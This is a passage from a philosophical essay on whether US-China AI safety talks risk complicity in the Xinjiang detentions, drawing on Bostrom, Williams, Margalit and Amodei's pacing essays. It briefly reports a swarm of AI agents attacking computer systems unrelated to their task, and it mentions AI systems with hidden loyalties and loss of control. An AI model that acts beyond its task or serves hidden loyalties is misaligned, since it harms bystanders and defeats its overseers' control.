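Bostrom thought 10¹⁶ was a cautious estimate because it leaves out people on other planets and minds that run on computers. When he included them, his estimate rose to 10⁵².

He derived a rule from these figures, which he called "maxipok". Anyone acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He described maxipok as a rule of thumb and accepted that morality has other aims, so it doesn't require ignoring persecution. But if reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives, those other aims will rarely change the result.

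The calculation gives people who may never exist the same weight as people alive today. Many philosophers reject that, but they can still apply the reasoning to the eight billion people who would die if extinction came soon.

### Wong and Sanders on China

Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, drew this conclusion about AI a few weeks after the Sanders panel. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026), he wrote that existential risks leave humanity "no choice but to come together" and put its geopolitical differences aside. He proposed that a joint committee maintain tests for dangerous behaviour such as power-seeking, that both governments track and neutralise AI agents built by malicious groups, and that universities in the two countries work together more openly.

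Wong's article doesn't mention Xinjiang, although his second proposal could affect people there. The two governments would have to agree on who counts as malicious, and Beijing has listed Uyghur exile groups as terrorist organisations.

In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, Sanders noted that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev negotiated nuclear arms control during the Cold War, and said the existential risk from AI "demands nothing less" from Trump and Xi. He asked for agreed "redlines" on dangerous AI behaviour and progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence. The statement doesn't mention persecution, but in *Don't Start Another Cold War* (2021), he had condemned China's "atrocious policies toward the Uyghur people" and its repression in Tibet and Hong Kong. He wanted Washington to keep pressing Beijing on these abuses while working with it on climate change,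 pandemics and nuclear weapons.

The consequentialist argument supports Sanders's earlier position better than it supports setting the differences aside. The lives that talks might save are a reason to hold them, but they justify silence about detentions only if speaking would put the talks at risk. If American officials could raise the detentions and keep the talks going, a consequentialist should want them to do both.

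### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that AI talks would lower the probability of human extinction by 1 in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, the expected benefit is:

8,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 80,000 lives

On the other side, suppose that the Chinese government detains a million people and that the talks contribute 0.1 percent to this. The expected cost is:

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 detentions

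Even if each detention were as bad as a death, the benefit would be 80 times the harm. Raising the contribution to 1 percent, the score the hotline official received in the illustration of Lepora and Goodin's formula, still leaves a ratio of eight to one. To break even at the lower contribution, the talks would need to reduce the risk of extinction by only 1 in 8 million. Adding Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives raises the benefit to 100 billion lives, and the detentions then barely affect the result.

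A deontologist may refuse to weigh detentions against lives, though a threshold deontologist would allow it once enough is at stake. For a strict consequentialist such as Kai Nielsen, someone who chooses rightly in a case like this has nothing to feel guilty about. But anyone who accepts the comparison still needs a reason to believe the estimates it relies on.

### Would talks change the risk at all?

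The figure of 1 in 100,000 could come from four guesses:

- AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction if nobody holds talks. (This is the lower end of Hinton's range.)
- One in 100 such catastrophes would start with an incident that one government could detect and the other could help to stop.
- The talks have a 10 percent chance of producing a channel that works.
- A warning sent through that channel has a 10 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe.

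Multiplying the four guesses gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000. Nobody has data for any of them. If the last three are each three times too high, the benefit falls from 80,000 lives to about 3,000, and if they are each three times too low, it rises to about 2.2 million. If the benefit is only 3,000 lives, a contribution of 1 percent to the detentions would be enough for the talks to do more harm than good.

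The record of earlier talks is too thin to narrow the range. China Books Review's *Before parity* credits the Biden administration with an important commitment that only humans would control nuclear weapons, but counts just one official dialogue on AI during its term. The nuclear commitment shows that the two governments can agree on a principle, but it is hard to say how much danger it removed, because neither is known to have planned to give AI control of its nuclear weapons.

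A larger agreement would do more good than the hotline but is less likely. The think tank IFP reports that in July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research, or limit its speed, through international coordination. IFP recommends using the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. Suppose a pacing agreement would cut extinction risk by one percentage point, and talks raise the chance of such an agreement by one percentage point. Talks would then reduce extinction risk by 1 in 10,000, which would save an expected 800,000 lives, ten times the benefit of the hotline. With numbers like these, most of the expected benefit of talks comes from an agreement that will probably never be reached.

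Bessent dismissed the idea on 8 September, saying "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that quotes him, replied that the administration had an obligation to try. This seems right, since asking the Chinese government is one of the few ways to learn what it would accept. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will reject any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks Washington would need to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

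China's own policy gives some grounds for hope. In September it published the third edition of its AI safety framework, which adds material on autonomous agents and self-improving AI. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), the researcher Gabriel Wagner sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Beijing and American executives who fear losing control. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, thinks neither government looks ready for a real loss-of-control incident. If she is right, even modest preparation could help.

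Talks could also increase the risk. Officials might rely on a hotline that fails when they need it, or politicians might point to the dialogue as a reason not to regulate AI at home. The 1 in 100,000 should be net of effects like these, and a pessimist could reasonably estimate that talks increase the risk overall.

### Tiny chances of vast gains

Some philosophers object to multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous benefit even when both numbers are sound. They call a theory fanatical if it ranks any certain good below a tiny chance of a large enough gain. In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet anyway and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. However improbable Pascal finds this, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet.

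The same reasoning can be used to justify complicity. Suppose a company wants to sell face-recognition software to the police in Xinjiang, and somebody suggests that the sale has a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of preventing extinction, perhaps by improving relations with Beijing. With 10⁵² future lives at stake, the sale is worth a trillion lives in expectation. Because this reasoning justifies equipping the police so easily, it gives little support to a hotline.

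One response is to ignore very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon suggested treating anything below 1 in 10,000 as zero, and the Marquis de Condorcet set his limit at 1 in 144,768. Buffon would ignore the 1 in 100,000 in the example and Condorcet would not. Any cut-off also gives odd results when people divide a project into parts. If 100 measures each lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, together they lower it by about 1 in 1,000. Someone who uses Buffon's limit would reject each measure separately but accept all 100 together.

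Fanaticism is hard to avoid altogether. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years, with a 99.9 percent chance of working. That looks like a good trade. He then offers 100 years at 99.9 percent of the previous chance, and so on. After about 11,500 swaps, the ticket is worth an unimaginably long life but has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of working.

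Someone who accepts every swap ends up as a fanatic. To avoid this, they must either turn down a vastly larger gain at some point to avoid a slightly greater risk, or deny that a series of improvements must end in something better than the start. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) argues for accepting fanaticism because the alternatives are worse.

The case for AI talks doesn't have to depend on how this dispute is resolved. If the risk of extinction is anywhere near 10 percent, the talks would slightly reduce a substantial danger, as a seat belt does on a single journey. The chance that a seat belt will save a life on one short trip is far below 1 in 100,000, and nobody thinks wearing one is fanatical. But good statistics support seat belts, whereas the mugger's promise and the 1 in 100,000 estimate are both made up. When the stakes are 10¹⁶ lives, almost any made-up probability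 is large enough to outweigh complicity. A reasonable safeguard is to require evidence that a particular form of cooperation would reduce the danger before multiplying by the number of future lives at stake.

#### How much future is at stake?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the gain may not be vast in the first place. The simplest model in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) assumes that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century and that each century it survives has the value *v*. The expected value of the future is then:

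*v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If people remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged, the expected value rises by *f* × *v*, where *v* is the value of one century of human life. Even removing all of this century's risk adds only *v*, because the danger returns in the next century.

Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century. Lowering it by 1 in 100,000 removes a 20,000th of it, so the talks are worth a 20,000th of a century. If a century contains about ten billion lives, the benefit is 500,000 lives instead of 100 billion. That still easily exceeds 1,000 detentions, but it no longer overwhelms every other consideration. Defenders of Bostrom's figures can answer that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards. They need to show this, since high risk today isn't enough to make the future enormous.

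### "If I don't, someone else will"

A scientist whom both governments invite onto a technical committee might reason that joining does no harm, because a colleague will take the seat if she declines and the detentions will continue either way. Jonathan Glover examined this defence in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), using scientists who work on chemical and biological weapons among his examples. He took a broadly consequentialist view and accepted that the defence is sometimes sound. But he warned that people overlook side effects, such as how one person's acceptance encourages others.

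Glover also showed how acts that seem to make no difference can add up. A hundred armed bandits enter a village where a hundred people each have a plate of a hundred beans, and each bandit eats one villager's lunch. The next time, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say that he harmed nobody, but all the plates are empty. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total. The same could be true of legitimation. One scientist's visit to Beijing may have no detectable effect on the government's reputation while a thousand visits have a clear one.

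William MacAskill gave the defence more weight in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He argued that someone choosing a career should compare what will happen if she takes a job with what will happen if somebody else does. If another employee would do much the same damage, a person who takes a well-paid job in a harmful industry and donates the money may do more good than a charity worker. He and Benjamin Todd were more cautious in later advice for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation they founded. They wrote that taking a seriously harmful job is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harm.

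The replaceability defence reduces the scientist's expected benefits as well as her expected harms. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that an equally good colleague would take her seat if she declined, and that otherwise none of the effects in the example would occur. Her expected contribution falls from 1,000 detentions to 100 and from 80,000 lives saved to 8,000, so the ratio stays at 80 to one. She can't claim credit for the hotline while dismissing her part in the repression because it would have happened anyway. Replaceability helps her case only if her replacement would do worse, for instance by handing over monitoring software she would have withheld.

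The replaceability argument helps governments even less than it helps a scientist whose committee seat another American could fill, because no other country can take America's place in an agreement between the United States and China. The argument also doesn't settle whether someone is complicit for those who, like Gardner, judge people by what they actually contributed.

### Despotism without an end

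The argument from huge stakes can also count against cooperation, because authoritarian lock-in could be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survives it. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord counts a dystopia that can never be undone as an existential catastrophe, including one that a small group imposes on everyone else. The persecution in Xinjiang doesn't meet this definition, because a later Chinese government could end it.

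The economist Bryan Caplan explained in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) why totalitarian governments have not lasted so far. They tended to soften when a leader died, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin and China did after Mao. They also existed alongside freer and richer countries, which made their failures obvious. Such a government could survive much longer if technology helped it choose loyal successors and it had no outside rivals.

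Caplan guessed there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His estimate was 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25 percent if it fell to one. He thought that an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction.

Despots also need other people, which limits them because soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can leak documents. Advanced AI could remove that limit too. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a leader could replace these people with AI systems loyal to the leader personally. They also warn about systems with hidden loyalties and about small groups with sole access to the most powerful models. They consider AI-enabled coups possible in established democracies as well as autocracies.

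In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, warned that AI could help create a global totalitarian dictatorship that watches everything people do. He worried most about the Chinese Communist Party, and acknowledged that "the Chinese people themselves" were the most likely victims of its AI-enabled repression.

#### The example with lock-in added

Suppose that the same talks which lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 raise the chance of a permanent world despotism by 1 in 50,000, and that such a despotism would be half as bad as extinction. The added harm is:

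8,000,000,000 × 1/50,000 × 0.5 = 80,000

This is equivalent to losing 80,000 lives, which exactly cancels the gain. That leaves the 1,000 detentions, which count against the talks.

Counting future generations doesn't restore the benefit. Multiplying the stakes by a million makes present detentions look trivial, but it enlarges the harms of permanent despotism and extinction equally. The result still depends on two tiny probabilities and on how bad despotism would be. In the table, both probabilities are fixed and the detentions are left out.

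| Badness of permanent despotism compared with extinction | Net effect of the talks, in expected lives |
|---|---|
| A tenth as bad | +64,000 |
| Half as bad | 0 |
| Equally bad | −80,000 |
| Twice as bad | −240,000 |

Caplan thought an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction, so on his view talks with these effects would be a disaster. But the 1 in 50,000 figure is invented, like the 1 in 100,000, and how plausible it is depends on the kind of cooperation. It is almost certainly too high for an incident hotline, which gives the Chinese government little technology and, as far as anyone can tell, little legitimacy.

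The worry is more serious for a pacing agreement that American companies obey and Chinese companies secretly break, because it could give a persecuting government the most powerful AI in the world. Caplan's concern about losing independent countries would apply to a global authority that could decide who may build advanced AI, but a treaty between two suspicious rivals is far from a world government.

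Cooperation might even make lock-in less likely. The coups that Davidson and colleagues describe depend on a few people controlling powerful systems that others don't know about. An agreement that required both governments to report dangerous capabilities and admit inspectors would make such a coup harder to arrange in either country.

### Amodei and the democracies' lead

Amodei based a policy on the fear of lock-in. After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Anthropic listed "the need for democracies to keep the lead" among the subjects the next summit should address. In May 2026, Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028, arguing that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in developing and using AI.

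*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei's September essay, added a call to slow down. He had become convinced that AI companies needed to improve their models less quickly, for two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
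2. Companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this was possible and they could verify compliance.

Amodei's conditions for a slowdown include his China policy. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes him as saying that any slowdown among American companies should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes. If they slowed by more, he argues, projects linked to the Communist Party would overtake them. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei predicts that those projects would ignore the risk of losing control, and that even if they kept control, China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. To protect the lead, he wanted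 the United States to stop selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

Amodei doesn't make the complicity objection, and his plan allows for an agreement with Beijing, which his own reasoning makes hard to avoid. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. If American companies were nine months ahead, they could slow down by at most nine months without losing first place. A two-year delay would therefore require slowing China too, either by restricting what it can buy or with its consent.

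Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. A government can combine restrictions with talks by offering to lift a restriction in exchange for a concession, roughly as Salib proposes. But The News International quotes Amodei's aim of keeping the democracies' lead "as large as possible". If Salib is right about permanent second place, Beijing has no reason to sign an agreement meant to preserve that lead.

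A reader also criticised the essay's tone in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), arguing that China would not negotiate with people who called it a "grave danger". The reader cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, but acknowledged that it didn't cover political leaders. Leaders may be less sensitive to such descriptions. Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed a nuclear treaty with Gorbachev in 1987. The American and Chinese governments began announcing their standing dialogue on AI eleven days after Stan reported Beijing's complaint about Amodei.

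Other critics attacked the evidence. Shultz objected that Amodei had implied, without support, that people in China were unconcerned about losing control of AI. The new Chinese safety framework gives this objection some support, although publishing a framework doesn't show that Chinese companies follow it. Shultz added that Amodei, in a television interview, would grant only that the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI for biological weapons.

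ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questioned seven assumptions in Anthropic's May paper, starting with the idea that the next two years would decide the competition. It pointed out that in January 2025 Amodei had expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, whereas the May paper's scenarios were set in 2028. This delay of a year or so is a reason to doubt that a country will win or lose for good at a single moment, but it seems a weak reason to dismiss the forecast, because AI has advanced so fast since January 2025.

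Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, complained about Amodei's interests, observing that his company, Anthropic, was winning the commercial race he wanted to slow down. In his essay, Amodei promises time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so the plan would suit Anthropic. That is a reason for someone else to estimate how large the lead is and how much of it democracies need, though it doesn't make Amodei's argument false.

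Bauschard accepted that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but found the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A country could be ahead in AI models and behind in factories, energy or robots, and Amodei did not explain how a small advantage in models would become military domination. This gap is serious because the chance of lock-in depends on that step. Bauschard also accused Amodei of inconsistency for fearing that AI would escape human control and then assuming that it would obey Beijing. That charge is weaker, because Amodei treated China losing control of its AI and China keeping control of it as separate risks.

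In November Amodei returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argued that America has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He backed three bills in Congress, including one on chip security. This answers Americans who use China as an excuse for taking no precautions, but it doesn't provide the extra time that only an agreement could. The Toda Peace Institute argued that if the risks are as large as Amodei says, they must be governed beyond the borders of a democratic coalition. It proposed giving an international body the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems, which is the kind of concentrated power that Caplan's figures give reason to avoid.

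Refusing to cooperate carries catastrophic risks too. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they believed the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage. Anyone who counts the risk of Chinese despotism as a reason not to cooperate therefore also has to consider the risks of an AI race, including war and the possibility that whoever wins, in Washington or in a company, uses AI to stay in power.

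## Are some agreements wrong whatever is at stake?

Someone can accept that AI talks might save many lives and still refuse to send a Uyghur exile back to China to keep the talks going. Bernard Williams defended this kind of refusal on the ground that the act would require a particular person to give up the commitments he lives by. Avishai Margalit argued that some agreements are wrong for anyone to make because of the cruelty they support. Other philosophers think that such limits are real but give way in extreme cases, and human extinction would be among the most extreme.

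### George and Jim

In *Against Utilitarianism*, an extract from a 1973 book, Williams describes George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him and the job will go to someone with no scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

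Jim is a traveller who arrives in the square of a small South American town, where soldiers have lined up twenty captives against a wall. The captain plans to kill them as a warning to others who might protest against the government. As a favour to his guest, he invites Jim to shoot one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen go free. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. The captives are begging Jim to accept.

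Utilitarians, who are consequentialists concerned with people's welfare, would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot. Williams thought they were wrong about George and probably right about Jim. But he denied that the answer in Jim's case was obvious, which it would be if only the number of deaths mattered.

Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019), a set of lecture notes, identifies two complaints in Williams's argument. One is about negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If Jim refuses, Pedro kills twenty people, and Williams thought a moral theory should distinguish between Pedro and Jim.

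The other complaint is about integrity, by which Williams meant the connection between a person's actions and the commitments he has built his life around. George's opposition to chemical weapons is such a commitment. A utilitarian treats it as one more preference to add to the total, and expects George to drop it as soon as a rival's enthusiasm for the work changes the result. Someone who lived like that would always be doing whatever other people's plans had made optimal, and would have little life of his own.

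George's situation is like that of the scientist who considers whether a colleague would take her seat on an AI committee, except that George's replacement would do more damage than he would. The replaceability defence is strongest in such cases, but Williams still didn't think it settled what George should do.

Critics reply that George is self-indulgent, because he keeps his hands clean while someone else develops deadlier weapons and his children go without. In his 1976 essay *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence*, Williams answered that this depends on George's motive. The criticism is fair if he refuses because he wants to be the sort of person who has no part in such things, since he is then thinking about himself, but not if he refuses because he is appalled by what the weapons do to people. Similarly, a scientist who turns down a place on a US-China committee may be thinking of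 the detainees in Xinjiang or of how membership would reflect on her.

This is a good defence of George's character, but it does nothing for anyone his replacement's weapons kill. Integrity also can't support a general ban on cooperation, because people have different commitments. A researcher who has spent her career trying to prevent an AI catastrophe might betray her commitments by staying away from the talks. Williams's argument could therefore justify one scientist in declining an invitation without giving her colleagues a reason to do the same.

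Jim's case supports cooperation less than it may seem to. Jim would save nineteen others from the same captain by shooting one captive, but AI talks would not rescue the detainees in Xinjiang.

### Margalit's rotten compromises

Margalit, an Israeli philosopher and a founder of the movement Peace Now, looked for a limit that would bind everyone. His book *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010) mostly defends compromise, including compromise that sacrifices some justice for peace. But he argues that people must avoid rotten compromises whatever the consequences. He defines these as agreements that establish or maintain an inhuman regime, meaning one of cruelty and humiliation.

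The book grew out of his 2005 lectures, published as *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace* (Margalit, 2006). In them he defines cruelty as a pattern of behaviour that wilfully causes pain and distress, and humiliation as treating human beings as if they were not human. He singles out this combination because he thinks that morality rests only on our shared humanity, and that a regime that treats some people as less than human therefore attacks the basis of morality.

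In *Margalit & Limits to Political Compromise*, Gillot-Assayag objects that humiliation is partly subjective. Some white Southerners, for example, felt humiliated when desegregation took away their privileged position. Margalit's definition mostly avoids this problem, because losing a privilege is very different from being treated as less than human, and a rotten compromise must also involve cruelty.

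Margalit thinks people are ambivalent about compromise because they have both an economic picture of politics, in which everything can be exchanged, and a religious picture, in which some things are holy and must not be traded. He links utilitarianism to the economic picture and Immanuel Kant's absolute duties to the religious one. His own theory allows almost all compromises and forbids only one kind.

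Margalit changed his mind about how strict the ban on rotten compromises should be. In the lectures, he called "come what may" an overstatement and allowed a rotten compromise if it was the only way to prevent much worse cruelty and humiliation. In the book's introduction, which the publisher of the German edition has released as an extract from *Über Kompromisse* (Margalit, 2011), he tells readers to take "at any price" very literally. He writes that rotten compromises are never justified and can at best be excused.

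Neither version deals well with extinction. An engineered pandemic could kill everyone without anybody treating the victims as less than human. Read literally, the exception in the lectures would allow a rotten compromise to prevent a permanent AI-enabled despotism, but not to prevent the painless end of humanity. Margalit was writing about war and peace and probably wasn't thinking of cases like this.

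Margalit came closest to discussing agreements on catastrophic risk in a talk about *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (Margalit, 2009), when someone asked about repressive governments with nuclear weapons. He said that a deal with an inhuman regime might be permissible if its weapons amounted to coercion, meaning a threat that leaves only options much worse than the status quo, but he admitted that he had no general answer. An accidental loss of control over AI would endanger both sides without either one threatening the other, so this exception doesn't clearly cover agreements to prevent it.

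Margalit rejected one argument from huge stakes. His "desert generation" test takes its name from the Israelites who died in the wilderness before their children reached the Promised Land. He held that people may choose hardship for the sake of their children, but nobody may impose cruelty on one generation so that later ones can live better. A compromise that tolerates cruelty must give its victims a realistic prospect of a different life within about a generation. The test rules out using Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives to justify a rotten compromise. It less clearly rules out counting the eight billion people alive now, who include the victims.

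### Munich

On 29 September 1938 Neville Chamberlain and Édouard Daladier, the British and French prime ministers, agreed at Munich to let Adolf Hitler take the Sudetenland, a mainly German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Margalit considers this a rotten compromise, mainly because of who signed it. He asks readers to imagine that Walther Rathenau, a respected statesman of the earlier German republic, had asked for the same territory in the name of self-determination. Rathenau's case might have been flawed, but an agreement with him would not have been rotten. Chamberlain's wish for peace was honourable, and trusting Hitler was an error of judgement. Margalit thinks the moral failure was to make a pact with "radical evil", which breaks moral rules and also tries to destroy the idea of morality.

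If Munich was rotten because of Hitler, its lesson for AI depends on whether the Chinese government belongs in the same category as his, and hardly anyone thinks it does. Margalit disliked comparisons with Hitler. He recalled that when Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956, the British prime minister Anthony Eden overreacted by treating the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, as another Mussolini.

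A government can be inhuman without being radically evil, but Margalit used even the word "inhuman" sparingly. In 2009 he said that Iran's government was not an inhuman regime, though it might be turning into one. His discussion of American slavery suggests that systematic cruelty to one group is enough to make a regime inhuman. By that standard, China's government could qualify because of its treatment of Uyghurs, as described by the UN human rights office, even though it treats most of its citizens very differently.

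### The alliance with Stalin, and Yalta

Margalit thought Winston Churchill was right to ally Britain with the Soviet Union in June 1941, despite Joseph Stalin's crimes. In passages that the philosopher John Gray quotes in The New York Review of Books, he attributes some six million deaths to the famine of 1932–33 and 700,000 to the Great Purge, and concludes that Stalin's record was then worse than Hitler's. But he thought Stalin still held, in a perverse form, the idea of a future for all humanity, whereas the Nazis divided humanity into races and denied that these races shared a morality.

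Gray agrees with Margalit about the alliance but not about the reason for it. He points out that Lenin had called the rich "vermin" and "fleas" and ordered public hangings of better-off peasants, so Soviet communism also placed large groups of people outside morality. He thinks Churchill chose the lesser of two radical evils. David Runciman objects in The National's *Let's not make a deal* that Margalit's distinction gives a lot of weight to intentions, and even the worst rulers can claim that they meant well.

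If Gray is right, a rule against ever dealing with radical evil would have forbidden the alliance that defeated Hitler. That is a strong reason to judge agreements by their terms as well as by who signs them.

Margalit argues that the agreement Churchill, Roosevelt and Stalin reached at Yalta in February 1945 was rotten because it accepted Stalin's cruel and humiliating rule over eastern Europe and led to the forced repatriation of over two million people. Most were Soviet soldiers whom the Germans had captured, though some had collaborated with the Nazis and some had never been Soviet citizens. British and American forces sent them back between 1945 and 1947, many to prison camps or execution.

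Eden, then foreign secretary, argued that this was necessary to maintain good relations with Moscow and bring home about 25,000 British and American prisoners from territory under Soviet control. Margalit found "not a shred of evidence" that refusing would have ended the alliance, or that the Soviets had threatened reprisals against the prisoners. He concluded that the Allies had acted out of convenience, not necessity.

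In *Compromise*, the theologian Nigel Biggar partly defends the Allies. He notes that the agreement mentioned repatriation without saying that it would be forced, and that it promised the liberated peoples a free choice of government. He also argues that the Allies could only suspect what would happen to the people they returned, and that those people had fought for the Nazis and arguably deserved punishment. If Gray's account is correct, this last point is mistaken, because most of them had simply been prisoners of war. The point about what the Allies knew is stronger. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* with the historian Serhii Plokhii, the Americans assumed that any decent government would want its soldiers back, while the Soviet authorities regarded capture as the worst of crimes. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for the later transports, when Allied soldiers had to force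 people onto the trains.

Margalit's verdict on eastern Europe seems harsh. The Red Army already occupied much of it, and he accepts that the Western Allies could do very little about that. The repatriations were different, because Allied soldiers carried them out.

### Is the cruelty part of what is agreed?

Margalit's judgements on Stalin suggest a way to test agreements without ranking dictators, which is to ask whether the cruelty is part of the agreement or only something one party also does. The wartime alliance committed its members to fighting Germany, while Stalin ran his camps separately. Under the Yalta agreement, as the Allies understood and applied it, they undertook to send people to those camps.

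The test fits Margalit's other examples too. The United States Constitution required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery, and in 2009 he called its acceptance of slavery a "cockroach in the soup", a term so bad that it spoils the whole agreement. (A "fly in the ointment", such as the clause in the Treaty of Versailles that blamed Germany for the First World War, is a bad term that leaves the rest worth having.) In 1884 and 1885 the United States and France recognised King Leopold II's murderous private colony in the Congo in return for trade advantages, so recognising the regime was itself their side of the bargain.

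Even the Munich agreement fails the test, although Margalit did not find its content rotten. It placed the Sudetenland's Jews and Hitler's German opponents under Nazi rule. The same terms would have meant something else if Rathenau had taken over the territory, so one can't interpret an agreement's terms without knowing who will carry them out.

A practical way to apply the test is to ask whether the agreement would still have a purpose if the persecution stopped. An incident hotline passes easily. Officials in Washington and Beijing would have the same reasons to warn each other about a runaway AI system if every detainee in Xinjiang had gone home, so the hotline's purpose does not depend on the detentions.

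An agreement to hand over dissidents would be wrong. Its whole purpose is to let the Chinese authorities punish people for what they have said, and American officials would have to deliver those people. It resembles the Yalta agreement to return Soviet citizens, on a smaller scale. It would still be wrong as one clause in an otherwise excellent treaty on AI, because it would spoil the whole treaty. The right response to such an offer is to ask for the treaty without the clause, rather than assume that China would refuse. Margalit criticizes Eden for a similar assumption, that the Soviets would retaliate, which Eden never tested.

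A promise of silence about detentions is harder to judge. It would have no purpose without the detentions, so the cruelty is part of the agreement. Margalit also warns against agreeing "even passively" to maintain an inhuman regime. But a promise helps to maintain the regime only if the silence makes some difference. If American officials agree to discuss only AI in the AI talks, and their colleagues keep raising Xinjiang everywhere else, the promise is close to an ordinary agenda.

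A promise that covered the whole government would be much worse. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the UN human rights office's assessment of Xinjiang. If two of the 19 had voted the other way, the debate would have been approved. A government that promised Beijing its vote in return for an AI agreement would be trading protection from scrutiny, much as France and the United States traded recognition in their deals with Leopold.

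Gillot-Assayag draws a stricter rule from Margalit's work, under which states may not compromise with any government that aims at cruelty or humiliation. If the Chinese government had such aims, the rule would also forbid the hotline. But a rule about aims brings back the argument over what Stalin wanted, and Margalit approved of the alliance with him.

The test can't replace Lepora and Goodin's questions about contribution. An agreement between two governments to share software for monitoring AI agents may not mention dissidents, but the police may still use the software against them. Vague terms, such as "malicious" in Brian Wong's proposal for neutralising AI agents, are another risk.

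### When enough lives are at stake

Suppose Beijing offers an agreement that is certain to prevent human extinction, and nothing else can prevent it, but Beijing will sign only if the United States hands over 100 Uyghur exiles. The agreement is rotten by the test. But if Washington refuses, everyone dies, including the exiles. Most people would find it very hard to say that Washington should refuse.

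Threshold deontologists build this reaction into their theory. The legal philosopher Michael Moore adopted the label in a 1989 article on torture. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander 2000) explains Moore's view that nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, even if that would produce the better outcome. But if the act would save enough people, it becomes permissible and perhaps obligatory. On this view, averting something horrible counts for more than making well-off people better off.

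Larry Alexander objected that any threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, torturing an innocent man to save 999 people is a grave wrong, but torturing him to save 1,000 may be a duty, although the thousandth person's life is worth no more than anyone else's. A threshold of 5,000 has the same problem. According to Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Alexander's basic worry is that deontologists add thresholds only to escape devastating counterexamples, and that nothing else in their theory supports them.

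Part of this objection applies to every vague boundary. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, yet some men are clearly bald. Likewise, someone can be sure that three lives are too few and a billion are enough without knowing where the threshold is.

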